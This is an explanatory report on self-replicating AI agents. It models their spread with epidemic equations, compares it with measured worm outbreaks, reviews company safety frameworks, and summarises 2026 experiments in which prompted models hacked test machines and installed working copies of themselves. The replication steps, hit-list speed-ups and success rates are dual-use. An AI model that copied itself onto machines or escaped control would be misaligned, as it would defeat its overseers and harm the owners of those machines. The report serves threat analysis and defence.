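# Containing Self-Replicating AI Agents with Lessons from Computer Worms

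## Self-replicating AI agents and the basic mathematics of spread

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Its two main parts are the model weights, which are the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, and the harness, which is the software that lets the model use tools and continue from one step to the next. Both are files, so anyone with the files and a powerful enough computer can run the agent. An agent that gained access to a second computer could in principle install itself there, and the copy could do the same. It would then spread much like a computer worm, which is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. Since the early 1990s, researchers have modelled self-spreading malicious programs with the equations that epidemiologists use for disease, and those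 equations also apply to AI agents with a few changes.

### What counts as self-replication

Self-exfiltration means that an agent copies its own weights out of the system meant to hold them. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, used the term early on in his post *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*. Self-replication means that an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. For the copy to count as working, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires the agent to deploy its weights, its application code and the software environment they run in, all without human supervision.

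Exfiltration and self-replication can each happen without the other. Stolen weights do nothing until someone runs them, and an agent built on an open-weight model can replicate without exfiltrating anything, because anyone can download the weights from a public site. Guarding the weights inside a company therefore helps keep a closed model from escaping but doesn't stop an open-weight model from spreading.

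In a borderline case, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes closed models that broke into a machine and installed an open model's weights there, since they had no access to their own. Strictly speaking, this is not self-replication, because the installed model is different from the original. Any further spread depends on the installed model's skill, not the original's.

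People use "self-replicating AI" for three situations that call for different defences.

A person may release an AI worm, which uses a language model to work out its attacks as it spreads. A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks and cannot infect a machine that lacks the flaws they exploit, but an AI worm can examine each machine and choose an attack to suit it. The person supplies the goal in the prompt, and each copy passes the prompt to the next, so the worm can spread even if the model has no tendency to spread on its own.

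An agent may instead copy itself on its own initiative. Air and colleagues divide self-replication into propensity (whether a system tries) and capability (whether it would succeed if it tried), and they measured only capability. A rogue agent also faces obstacles that a released worm can avoid. If it runs on a company's closed model, it has to copy the weights out or rebuild something equivalent, and the strongest models need hardware that few machines have. The released worm seems the more immediate risk, since it needs only a willing human and a public model.

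Finally, text can spread between agents without any model moving. An agent reads a message, follows an instruction hidden in it and passes the message on.

### One replication cycle

Whether a person or the agent itself starts the process, spreading onto other people's machines takes the same five steps.

1. *Find a machine.* It must be reachable and have a weakness the agent can exploit. It also needs enough graphics-processor memory to run the model and enough disk space to hold it, a condition that older worms did not face.
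2. *Gain control*, normally with administrator rights.
3. *Move the weights*, either directly from the machine the agent already occupies or by download from a public site. The larger open model that Air and colleagues used takes up about 119 gigabytes.
4. *Get the model running.* The agent installs the software that serves the model, loads the weights and checks that the model answers.
5. *Start the copy.* The agent puts the harness and the goal in place and launches a new agent, which goes back to step one.

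Researchers divide this sequence differently. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) has three stages: detecting the vulnerability, exploiting it, and launching an independent replica. Air and colleagues track eight milestones, four for the break-in and four for the replication. They count a run as a success once the new model responds, and they score separately whether the replica goes on to attack another machine. Estimates of spread depend on that last step, because a compromised machine with a running model but no active agent doesn't infect other machines.

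Because the steps form a chain, their success rates multiply. If each of the five steps works 80% of the time, the whole cycle works about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Reducing any one step's success rate to 20% lowers the cycle's to about 8%, so a defender can make replication much less likely to succeed without blocking any step completely.

An agent can retry a failed attack. In the experiment behind *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, individual attacks were unreliable, but active replicas could keep returning to difficult targets until something worked. If each attempt has a 33% chance of success and attempts are independent, five attempts give about an 86% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because they will all fail if the machine has no flaw that the agent can find.

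### Where the worry came from

The idea entered AI safety work through ARC Evals, a non-profit, now called METR, that tests models for dangerous abilities. In 2023 it proposed "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) as a cluster of abilities to watch for. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) considered a system capable of ARA to the extent that it could make money, buy computing power, install its own weights and harness on new systems while improving itself, and drop failing strategies. They tested four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude on twelve tasks, each of which they thought easier than ARA itself. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

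They cared about this because a population of copies is hard to put limits on. A developer can test one agent and estimate the worst it might do, but that is much harder for thousands or millions of copies that run for years outside anyone's control and spend what they earn on making more. Kinniment and colleagues left self-exfiltration out of the definition so that the threshold would still apply if a model's weights had already leaked. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan and colleagues later described self-replication as the essential step by which an AI could form a fleet of agents and go out of control.

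In the ARA scenario, an agent rents servers with money it has earned, so it grows only as fast as its income allows. Epidemic models apply to worms and to agents that break into servers, because these grow as fast as they can find victims.

### How company safety frameworks have treated it

Anthropic and OpenAI both included replication in their safety frameworks and later gave it less weight. Air and colleagues briefly summarise these changes, and the companies' own documents support the summary, with some qualifications.

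In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) made "autonomous replication in the lab" one of two triggers for its third safety level, ASL-3, which called for much stronger protection of model weights. A model would meet this trigger with a 50% success rate over a list of tasks, but Anthropic did not expect a model at that level to survive in the wild. Its early guess for the next level, ASL-4, included a model that could replicate and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely, though focused human effort could still stop it. The policy also listed a model's escape during internal use among its "containment risks".

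In October 2024 Anthropic turned the trigger into a checkpoint. It did so because it had come to think that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not call for ASL-3, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Reaching the checkpoint would prompt further testing and faster preparation of safeguards. The checkpoint measured whether a model could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, a more general ability than replication. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary, objected that containment in the old policy had covered models that exfiltrate themselves, while the new policy dealt only with security against theft.

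Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. It gave a general reason, not specific to replication, which was that preset capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it had expected (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026), in effect from July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and one for automated research, but none for replication. The closest is the threshold for misaligned systems, which focuses on sabotage.

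In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* split up an older category, "Model Autonomy", and placed autonomous replication and adaptation among its "Research Categories". OpenAI studies these but does not tie them to release decisions as it does its "Tracked Categories". Its stated reason is that the threat model was not yet mature enough. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical essay, rejects that reasoning and argues that defending only against moves one can spell out in advance is bound to fail, especially with autonomous replication.

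Air and colleagues correctly conclude that the ability to replicate no longer restricts OpenAI's releases by itself. But OpenAI's definition of replication excludes harm that relies on abilities it tracks elsewhere, such as hacking. A model that can automate cyber operations from end to end against reasonably hardened targets reaches the "High" threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing such a model. A model capable of driving a serious AI worm would therefore probably still need safeguards before release. An agent that spreads by renting servers or using access it already has no longer faces that requirement. OpenAI has since published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which includes a risk tier for loss of control.

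### The epidemic equations

All these thresholds concern what a single agent can do. Whether a population of copies grows or dies out is a separate question, and simple mathematics can answer much of it. Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied epidemic models to computer viruses in a 1991 paper.

The simplest version is the susceptible-infected model. Let N be the number of susceptible machines at the start, meaning machines the worm could take over if it reached them. Let I be the number it has infected so far. Let b be the infection rate: the number of machines that one infected machine takes over per hour while nearly all the others are still free. Then

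dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N)

The left side is how fast the number of infected machines grows, in machines per hour. On the right, bI is the number of machines the infected ones would take over each hour if every target were still uninfected. The bracketed term is the share of targets that are still uninfected, and it discounts attacks on machines already infected.

At first the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. Growth peaks when half the machines are infected, at bN/4 machines per hour, and then slows as targets run out. The curve of I over time has the shape of a stretched S. Its exact form, with I₀ infected machines at time t = 0, is

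I(t) = N / (1 + (N/I₀ − 1)e^(−bt))

Going from 1% infected to 99% takes about 9.2/b hours however large N is. With b = 0.5 that comes to some 18 hours.

This model has only one ending, with every susceptible machine infected, because nobody in it fights back. So let g be the removal rate, the share of infected machines that defenders clean, isolate or switch off per hour:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N) − gI

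An infected machine now lasts 1/g hours on average and takes over b others per hour while it lasts. Multiply the two and you get the reproduction number, the average number of new infections that one infected machine causes early on:

R = b/g

If R is below 1, each infected machine fails to replace itself and the outbreak shrinks. If R is above 1, it grows, and early on the number of infected machines doubles every

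ln 2/(b − g) hours, where ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

The later course of the outbreak depends on how defenders clean infected machines. In the equation above, the worm can reinfect a cleaned machine, so the outbreak settles at N(1 − 1/R) infected machines, which is half of all machines when R = 2. If cleaning also fixes the vulnerability, cleaned machines can't be reinfected and the outbreak eventually ends, though at R = 2 it will have infected about 80% of machines by then.

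### A worked example

In a hypothetical network of 10,000 machines, 1,000 are susceptible and one is infected. The infected machine attacks 20 others per hour. One in ten of those is susceptible, and one in four attacks on a susceptible machine succeeds, so the infected machine initially causes b = 20 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.5 new infections per hour. Defenders remove a tenth of the infected machines per hour, so g = 0.1. These figures were chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates.

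R is then 0.5/0.1 = 5, and the doubling time is 0.693/0.4, or about 1.7 hours. After ten hours the full equation gives 51 infected machines. Left alone, the outbreak levels off at 800. The defender can now halve the rate of attacks, triple the removal rate, or do both:

| Measure | b | g | R | Early course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | doubles every 1.7 hours |
| Half the attacks | 0.25 | 0.1 | 2.5 | doubles every 4.6 hours |
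| Triple the removal | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 | doubles every 3.5 hours |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.83 | halves every 14 hours |

Stopping the outbreak takes both measures together. With R = 0.83, one infected machine leads on average to about six infections, including its own. Halving the attacks also more than doubles the doubling time, because growth depends on b minus g, and halving b cuts that difference by more than half.

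In this model, an outbreak that begins with one machine has a 1/R probability of dying out by chance before it spreads widely, so even at R = 5 one release in five fails. This gives little protection against an attacker who can release the worm again.

### Where the simple model goes wrong

The equations assume that a new copy attacks at once. An AI agent has to move a very large file and load a model first. Suppose this takes d hours. Defenders will remove some copies before they have attacked anything, and R falls to

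R = (b/g)e^(−gd)

With the example's original figures, a five-hour delay reduces R from 5 to about 3. The delay also lengthens the generation time, the time between one machine's infection and the infections it causes. R determines whether an outbreak grows, and the generation time strongly affects how fast. If every machine produced its R successors exactly T hours after its own infection, the doubling time would be T × ln 2/ln R. At R = 3, the doubling time is 38 minutes when T is one hour and more than six hours when T is ten hours.

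A second assumption is that an infected machine can reach every other machine equally easily. Kephart and White questioned this in 1991 and modelled machines as a graph whose links showed which machine could infect which. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) supported them with a statistical study of virus incidents in a large, stable population of office PCs. Only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared there, partly because many fell below the epidemic threshold. The successful ones spread more slowly than exponentially, which is consistent with people swapping software mostly within small local groups. Kephart, White and Chess also found in *Computers and epidemiology* (1993) that central reporting and response within an organisation worked well as a defence.

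The slow spread of those viruses offers little reassurance, because they moved when people exchanged software and were confined to the circles of people who exchanged it. A worm that searches the network on its own is not confined in this way unless someone has divided the network beforehand.

The model also treats b and N as constants, which is probably its weakest point for an AI worm. An agent that works out a new kind of attack during an outbreak raises its success rate and makes previously safe machines susceptible. A patch does the reverse, so a defender's measurement of b may be wrong within hours.

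### What a defender can change

The worked example already split b into its factors. Writing c for the machines that an infected machine attacks per hour, s for the share of those that are susceptible and p for the chance that an attack on a susceptible machine succeeds, R without any delay is c × s × p/g. Adding the delay gives five quantities to work on:

- *Contacts* (c): how many other machines an infected machine can reach and attack per hour.
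- *Success per contact* (p): how often an attack on a susceptible machine ends in a working copy that attacks in its turn.
- *Susceptible machines* (N, and with it s): how many machines have both a usable weakness and the hardware to run the model.
- *Generation time*: how long a new copy needs before it causes infections of its own, which for an AI agent includes moving or downloading the weights.
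- *Removal rate* (g): how quickly defenders find infected machines and clean, isolate or switch them off.

R is proportional to the product of contacts, success rate and susceptible share, so halving any one of them halves R. Doubling the removal rate cuts R by at least half.

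## How fast past computer worms spread and what limited them

Researchers have measured a few worm outbreaks closely, and the best measured include Code Red in 2001, Slammer in 2003, Witty in 2004 and Mirai in 2016. Their early doubling times ranged from 8.5 seconds to 76 minutes, and a different factor limited the spread of each.

### Random scanning

All four worms looked for victims by trying internet addresses more or less at random. An address in the system they used (IPv4) is a 32-bit number, so there are 2³² addresses, or about 4.3 billion. If N of them belong to susceptible machines, a random try hits one with probability N/2³². A copy that tries c addresses per second therefore starts out infecting

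b = cN/2³²

machines per second, provided that every try on a susceptible machine succeeds. This is the infection rate b of the basic equations, with the susceptible share written out as N/2³². As long as nobody removes infected machines, the doubling time is ln 2/b.

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, called this the random constant spread model. It assumes that every copy scans at the same rate, that firewalls block nothing, and that nobody patches or cleans a machine during the outbreak. Growth depends only on the product of the scan rate c and the number of vulnerable machines N, so a worm with a tenth of the targets grows just as fast if it scans ten times as quickly. Running uncommon software therefore protects only against worms that scan slowly.

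### Code Red and the wait for replies

Code Red attacked a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Its first version barely spread because every copy started its random-number generator from the same value and so tried the same addresses. A corrected version appeared at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July 2001. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, reports more than 359,000 addresses infected in under 14 hours. The count came mainly from a "network telescope", a large block of unused internet addresses where almost any incoming traffic is suspicious.

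Staniford and colleagues fitted the model to the number of probes reaching one organisation each hour and found b = 1.8 per hour, giving a doubling time of about 23 minutes. Two checks support the fit. Under the model, a worm starting from one machine should infect half of N = 359,000 machines after (ln N)/b, or 7.1 hours, and the midpoint of the fitted curve falls 6.9 hours after the worm appeared. Growth should peak at bN/4, or about 2,700 machines per minute. Moore and colleagues recorded a peak of about 2,000, but they lost some data around that time.

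The formula is less accurate when the infection rate is calculated from the scanning rate. Infected machines sent about 11 probes per second, which with N = 359,000 gives 3.3 infections per hour, nearly twice the fitted value of 1.8. The fitted value corresponds to only six probes per second. Firewalls, lost packets and machines that were switched off could explain much of the gap. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives Code Red's doubling time as 37 minutes, so the figure is only approximate even for this well-studied outbreak.

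Waiting for replies limited how fast Code Red could spread, so a faster internet connection would have made little difference. Each copy ran 99 scanning threads, and each thread had to open a connection and wait for a reply before trying another address. Most addresses never replied, and a thread timed out only after 21 seconds. If no address had replied, each copy would have tried 99/21, or about 4.7, addresses per second.

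The same code became active again on 1 August, after some owners had patched their servers. This time the fit gave b = 0.7 per hour. Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems. But when Moore and colleagues probed a daily sample of the machines infected in July, they found only about 32% patched before the worm returned. The growth rate fell when N fell, as the formula predicts, but it fell further than the patching survey can explain. Estimating the number of susceptible machines from a growth rate alone is therefore risky.

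### Slammer and the limit of bandwidth

Slammer, which began spreading on 25 January 2003, fitted into a single 404-byte packet and infected a vulnerable database server as soon as that packet arrived. Because a copy didn't have to wait for replies, it could send packets as fast as its connection allowed. Moore and colleagues estimated that each copy sent an average of about 4,000 packets per second in the early phase.

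They recorded about 75,000 infected addresses. With those two figures, the formula gives a doubling time of ten seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, the same team's technical report (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), gives 8.5 seconds. The formula would give the same result if about 88,000 machines had been susceptible, which is quite possible, since 75,000 was a minimum. Slammer had perhaps a quarter as many targets as Code Red but scanned several hundred times as fast, and it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

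After about three minutes, the Slammer worm's total scanning rate levelled off at around 55 million packets per second, because its copies were sending so fast that they competed with one another for the same links. That was less than a fifth of the 300 million packets per second that 75,000 copies would have sent at 4,000 each.

Administrators reacted quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour, many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic, which was easy to recognise and used a port that few critical services needed. The blocking eased network congestion but prevented few infections, because the worm had already reached almost every vulnerable machine.

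### Witty and the small population

The Witty worm appeared on 19 March 2004, one day after the flaw it exploited was publicly announced. The flaw was in security products made by a single company, and only about 12,000 machines were vulnerable. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) found that the number of active infected machines stopped growing after about 45 minutes.

Like Slammer, Witty fit into one packet and sent copies as fast as the connection allowed. The average infected machine sent 357 packets per second over the outbreak and 970 at its peak. At these rates, the formula gives doubling times of about 12 and 4 minutes. Witty grew faster than Code Red even though it had only about a thirtieth as many targets.

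A quirk in Witty's random-number generator allows an unusually clean test of how scanning rate affects the speed of infection. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, found that the generator never produced about 10% of internet addresses and produced another 10% twice as often as the rest. Among machines infected in the first 75 minutes, they compared how quickly the worm reached those at ordinary and doubly scanned addresses. After 1,000 seconds, about a third of the ordinary group was infected, so a machine scanned at the normal rate had about a two-thirds chance of escaping for that long. At double the rate, the chance of escaping should be (2/3)², which predicts that about 56% of the doubly scanned group would be infected, and the actual figure was about half.

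Researchers dispute how Witty started. Shannon and Moore saw 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds and put the odds of a single copy infecting that many by chance at worse than one in 10⁶⁰⁷. They concluded that the attacker either had a list of targets or already controlled a set of machines. Kumar and colleagues traced most of these early machines to one US military installation and argued that the attacker had used a target list.

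Errata Security (2014) offered another explanation, that some of the vulnerable products monitored whole networks and could be infected by any packet that passed, even one addressed to another machine. A device monitoring 16 million addresses was therefore 16 million times as likely to be infected as an ordinary computer. Each copy of Witty carried leftover data from the memory of earlier victims. If a hundred machines had been targeted separately, they should have left about a hundred different traces, but Errata Security found two.

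Kumar and colleagues had considered monitoring devices and rejected the idea, because many of the early machines began scanning before any worm packet had reached their own block of addresses. But if Errata Security is right, these devices were watching traffic at other bases while using addresses from their home block, so the timing doesn't rule them out. The monitoring explanation seems the stronger of the two, though it depends partly on inference about how the Army had arranged its network.

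The dispute over how Witty started matters little for its speed. Growing from one infected machine to 110 takes about seven doublings, or half an hour at Witty's faster rate. In *Analyzing the Attacker*, Weaver and Ellis (2004) accepted that the attacker had prepared the worm's start but called the preparation "almost superfluous", since the worm would have spread worldwide in under two hours without it.

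Witty also destroyed its hosts by overwriting random parts of their disks. Half of the infected machines were inactive after twelve hours, and Shannon and Moore thought crashes had contributed more to this than filtering or cleanup. That is equivalent to a constant removal rate of about 6% per hour. At Witty's infection rate of 3.6 to 10 per hour, infections doubled in minutes and R was roughly between 60 and 170, so removal was too slow to contain the worm.

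### Mirai and factory-set passwords

Mirai spread among routers, cameras and other small connected devices, many of them in homes. It got in by trying a built-in list of common usernames and passwords, most of them set at the factory. According to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, Mirai began on 1 August 2016 from a single hosting address, doubled every 76 minutes in the early hours and had infected over 65,000 devices by the end of the first day. Growing from one device to 65,000 takes sixteen doublings, or about 20 hours at that pace, so the early growth must have lasted for much of the day.

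*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017) followed the outbreak for seven months and found a peak of 600,000 infections. Mirai was the slowest of the four worms at the start but became the largest. It could infect only devices that still accepted a password from its list, but there were a great many of them.

| Outbreak | Machines infected | Early doubling time | Main limit |
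|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | about 359,000 in 14 hours | 23 to 37 minutes | waiting for replies |
| Slammer, January 2003 | at least 75,000, most within 10 minutes | 8.5 seconds | bandwidth |
| Witty, March 2004 | about 12,000, most within 45 minutes | 4 to 12 minutes (calculated from the formula) | small susceptible population |
| Mirai, from August 2016 | 65,000 in a day, 600,000 at its peak | 76 minutes | devices with guessable passwords |

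The table includes only outbreaks that spread widely. Most new viruses and worms die out without infecting many computers, and researchers rarely measure those in such detail. The table therefore shows how fast a worm can spread once it takes off, but not how often released worms take off.

### Why real outbreaks slow down early

In the random-scanning model, an outbreak slows only because it runs out of targets, and the number of infected machines never falls. But Code Red's scanning traffic began to decline at around 20:00 UTC on 19 July, four hours before the worm was programmed to stop.

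Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, explained the decline with a "two-factor" model. One factor is congestion: the worm's own traffic overloads routers and slows its scanning. The other is human response, as people clean infected machines and protect others before the worm reaches them. If S is the number of machines still susceptible, their equation in this report's notation is

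dI/dt = b₀(1 − I/N)³ × I × S/N − gI

The term (1 − I/N)³ represents congestion. With 30% of machines infected at the same time, each copy scans at about a third of its original rate, and with half infected, at an eighth. The last term, gI, is the cleaning of infected machines. People also protect machines that are still susceptible, which reduces S. The model assumes that they do this faster as more machines have been infected, so awareness spreads rather like the worm itself:

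dS/dt = −b₀(1 − I/N)³ × I × S/N − mJS/N

Here J is the number of machines infected so far, including those since cleaned, and m sets how strongly people react. Zou and colleagues used b₀ = 0.8, g = 0.05 and m = 0.06, which gives a starting R of 16. The number of infected machines peaks when congestion, infection and patching have together reduced the current reproduction number to 1.

With these values, the model reproduces the late decline. It also implies that Code Red had infected only about 60% of susceptible online machines by 19:00 UTC, compared with almost all of them in the simple model. Zou and colleagues warned that forecasts from the simple model will always overestimate a worm's spread.

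The model's good fit is weaker evidence for their explanation than it looks, because they chose the values to match the data. They also point out that more than 150,000 infected machines had become inactive before midnight. But Moore and colleagues found that most machines stopped in the last hour before midnight, and attributed this to the worm's own timer. When Code Red returned in August, the number of active machines rose and fell with the working day, apparently because many were office computers that people switched off in the evening. Some of what is modeled as human response may have been routine evening shutdowns.

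The evidence that congestion slowed worms is better for the faster outbreaks. Slammer's total scanning rate visibly leveled off. Kumar and colleagues compared how fast each Witty-infected machine sent packets with how fast those packets arrived, and the arrival rate was often much lower. Defenders can't rely on congestion, because it sets in only after a worm has spread widely and it also disrupts everyone else's traffic.

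### What a prepared target list adds

A randomly scanning worm spends most of its time getting started. At Code Red's fitted rate, a worm needs about seven hours to infect half of its targets, and it spends about the first five growing from one infected machine to 10,000.

Staniford and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could skip this phase with a "hit list" of 10,000 to 50,000 likely targets, drawn up before release. Each time the worm infects a machine on the list, it gives the new copy half of the remaining entries. Even if only 10 to 20% of the entries are vulnerable, the worm gets through the list in seconds. Starting from I₀ infected machines instead of one saves the worm about ln(I₀)/b in time. The list doesn't change the infection rate b or the reproduction number, so it mainly takes away the defender's warning time.

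In a simulation with 300,000 vulnerable machines, a worm that scanned 100 addresses per second infected nearly all of them in under an hour. With a list of 10,000 targets and a way to avoid duplicate scans, it took about 15 minutes.

A worm can spread faster if it has a list of nearly every possible target. Code Red had to try about 12,000 random addresses to find one vulnerable machine. Staniford and colleagues estimated that a worm with a full list of web servers and a new flaw in Microsoft's server software would find one in about four tries. With almost no searching, its speed depends on the generation time and on how many machines each copy infects. If each copy infects ten others, the worm can reach three million servers in seven generations, and the researchers calculated that this could take less than 30 seconds.

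Staniford and three colleagues later decided that even this was far too slow. *The math behind Flash Worms* quotes the abstract of their 2004 paper, which reports a simulation in which a single-packet worm with a complete list of targets infected 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. These studies were of hypothetical worms, and their results depend on the worm being tiny.

### What carries over to AI agents

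An AI agent that searches for targets at random should show the same relationship between scanning rate, number of targets and growth. Machines with enough graphics memory to run a capable model are a small minority, as Witty's targets were, and within an hour or so Witty found nearly all the victims it could reach. But it did so by trying hundreds of addresses per second and infecting any susceptible machine with one packet. An agent that has to examine each machine and work out an attack will get through far fewer targets in the same time, so it would probably depend more on choosing them well. Staniford and colleagues noted that a worm can choose targets using information stored on the machines it infects, such as lists of other computers they connect to, and the Morris worm did this in 1988.

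File size is a bigger difference. Code Red was about 4 kilobytes, and Slammer used a single 404-byte packet to find a machine, break into it and deliver the worm. The 119-gigabyte model that Air and colleagues used is roughly 300 million times the size of that packet. Transferring it lengthens the generation time so much that the doubling times in the table can't serve as estimates for AI agents.

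All four worms also carried fixed attacks, so every patch or changed password reduced the number of machines they could infect. The warning that simple forecasts always overestimate spread depends on attacks being fixed, so it may not hold for an agent that finds new ways to break in during the outbreak.

Nimda, a worm released in September 2001, had at least five ways to spread, including email, shared folders and back doors left by an earlier worm. At the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, its probes rose from almost none to nearly 100 per second within half an hour. Email helped it get past firewalls that would have stopped a scanning worm, and it stayed active on the internet for months. Its author had written all of these methods in advance, so Nimda gives some idea of what a worm gains from having several attacks, but not from inventing new ones.

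Researchers could measure these outbreaks so well because the worms tried random addresses and soon hit network telescopes, which monitor unused addresses. A worm that picks its targets from a list, or from files on the machines it has infected, might never touch an unused address. Staniford and colleagues also described "contagion" worms, which would spread more slowly by travelling only over connections that computers were already making. An AI agent that spread in either of these ways could be well established before anyone had the data to estimate its doubling time.

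## What AI agents have done in replication experiments

In 2026 three teams measured how often language models succeed at parts of the replication sequence: breaking into a machine, moving their weights there and getting them running. Past worms provide no data on this. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, did its work in May, a group centred on the University of Toronto in June, and Anthropic in October. All three told the model to spread, so their results show what models can do when instructed. There is less evidence on whether a model would try to replicate without being told to, and it comes from other experiments.

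### Tests of the separate steps

The earliest experiments gave the agent free access to its target. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, could set up running copies of themselves on a separate filesystem. ("B" means billions of parameters, the numbers that make up the weights.) Llama succeeded 50% of the time and Qwen 90%, according to *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a forum essay on the study. The essay found gaps in the statistics but noted that both models were weaker than the best of their day. Air and colleagues report that in a later Fudan study, by Pan and colleagues, the smaller Qwen2.5 32B replicated in 70% of attempts when it had direct access to the target.

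In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues divided the problem much more finely in *RepliBench*, a benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute with 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining resources, exfiltrating model weights, replicating onto new hardware and staying there for long periods. They concluded that the frontier models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but could do many of its components and were improving rapidly. Models were good at obtaining computing power, for instance by navigating a cloud provider's website, according to the institute's summary. They struggled to replicate onto that computing power and to keep their access to it.

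The strongest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. The measure was lenient because one success in ten attempts was enough for credit. An agent with a 7% chance of success on each attempt has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A worm can also retry, so the measure isn't unreasonable. However, the Institute warned that passing every component task would not guarantee replication from end to end.

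### Breaking in and copying

Air and colleagues, at Palisade, tested the break-in and the copying together. Each run used two isolated containers on one server, which behaved like separate machines. One held the agent, and the other held a web application with a single planted weakness. The researchers prompted the agent to break in, obtain login details for the machine and set up a full copy of the model and harness there, and did not intervene after that. They ran more than a thousand experiments, using general-purpose harnesses and models that they had not trained for the task.

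Against the first target, the Claude and Qwen models did as follows. The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Full control of target | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 36% | 0% |
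| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 58% | 33% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy, while GPT-5.4 did so in 33% of the runs it didn't refuse.

The replication success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, from Opus 4 in May 2025 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an outside commentator named Casanova-Mazet identified this increase as the new part of the study. The whole gain came from better system administration. Opus 4 already took full control of the target in every run, so the target was too easy to show whether later models had also become better at breaking in. But Opus 4 usually failed at the installation. It transferred the model weights in 8 of 36 runs, started the software that serves the model in 4, and got an answer from the new model in 2.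 Opus 4.5 transferred the weights in 32 of 37 runs but got an answer in only 6. Opus 4.6 transferred them in 35 of 36 and got an answer in 29.

The Qwen models failed at other stages. One agent broke in and then launched a second to do the copying, because the whole job would overfill a single agent's context window (the most text a model can take into account at once). Qwen3.5-122B gained full control in 30 runs, but in half of those the second agent never started. Qwen3.6-27B gained control in 28 runs and moved its weights in 27 of them, but failed to start the copied model in 11. It therefore replicated in 57% of the runs where it gained control, not far from the 70% that Pan and colleagues found for a model of similar size. Air and colleagues attribute most failures in the copying phase to full context windows and transfers that timed out. If they are right, a better harness could raise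 these rates without a better model.

Leaving refusals out of the success rate makes sense for open-weight models, since anyone can remove the refusals by further training, but it overstates what an attacker could get from a closed model. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's success rate falls from 33% to 15% and Opus 4.6's falls from 81% to about 72%.

The paper also says that Qwen3.6-27B "matches" GPT-5.4, but the comparison is loose. The closed models copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, which need two high-end graphics processors, while Qwen3.6-27B copied its own smaller files to a machine with one. The harnesses also differed. With only 48 runs, a measured rate of 33% is compatible with a true rate between about 22% and 47%.

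In most successful runs, the agent copied the weights directly from the machine it was already on. In a minority, it worked out without anyone suggesting it that the same model was on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and downloaded it from there. Opus 4.6 downloaded the model this way most often.

### Copies that make further copies

An outbreak requires new copies to attack further machines. Air and colleagues saved the state of machines that Qwen3.5-122B had taken over and started new runs from them against new targets. Excluding refusals, 9% of these second-hop runs and 6% of third-hop runs produced a working copy. At these rates and the 19% rate for the first hop, a chain with one try at each hop would complete all three about once in a thousand attempts. Most failures again came after the break-in, since the agents gained full control of the target in 94% of second-hop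 runs and 96% of third-hop runs. The targets differed from hop to hop, so the falling success rate doesn't prove that copies get worse with each generation.

A separate demonstration used Qwen3.6-27B and four rented servers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. From a single prompt on the Canadian server, the agent spread to the other three in 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per hop, and exploited a different weakness on each. The researchers then stopped the chain while the last copy could still attack. This single chain shows that the sequence is possible, but not how often it would succeed. The agents didn't have to look for victims, because the researchers had set up every server so that the target name in the prompt led to the next machine.

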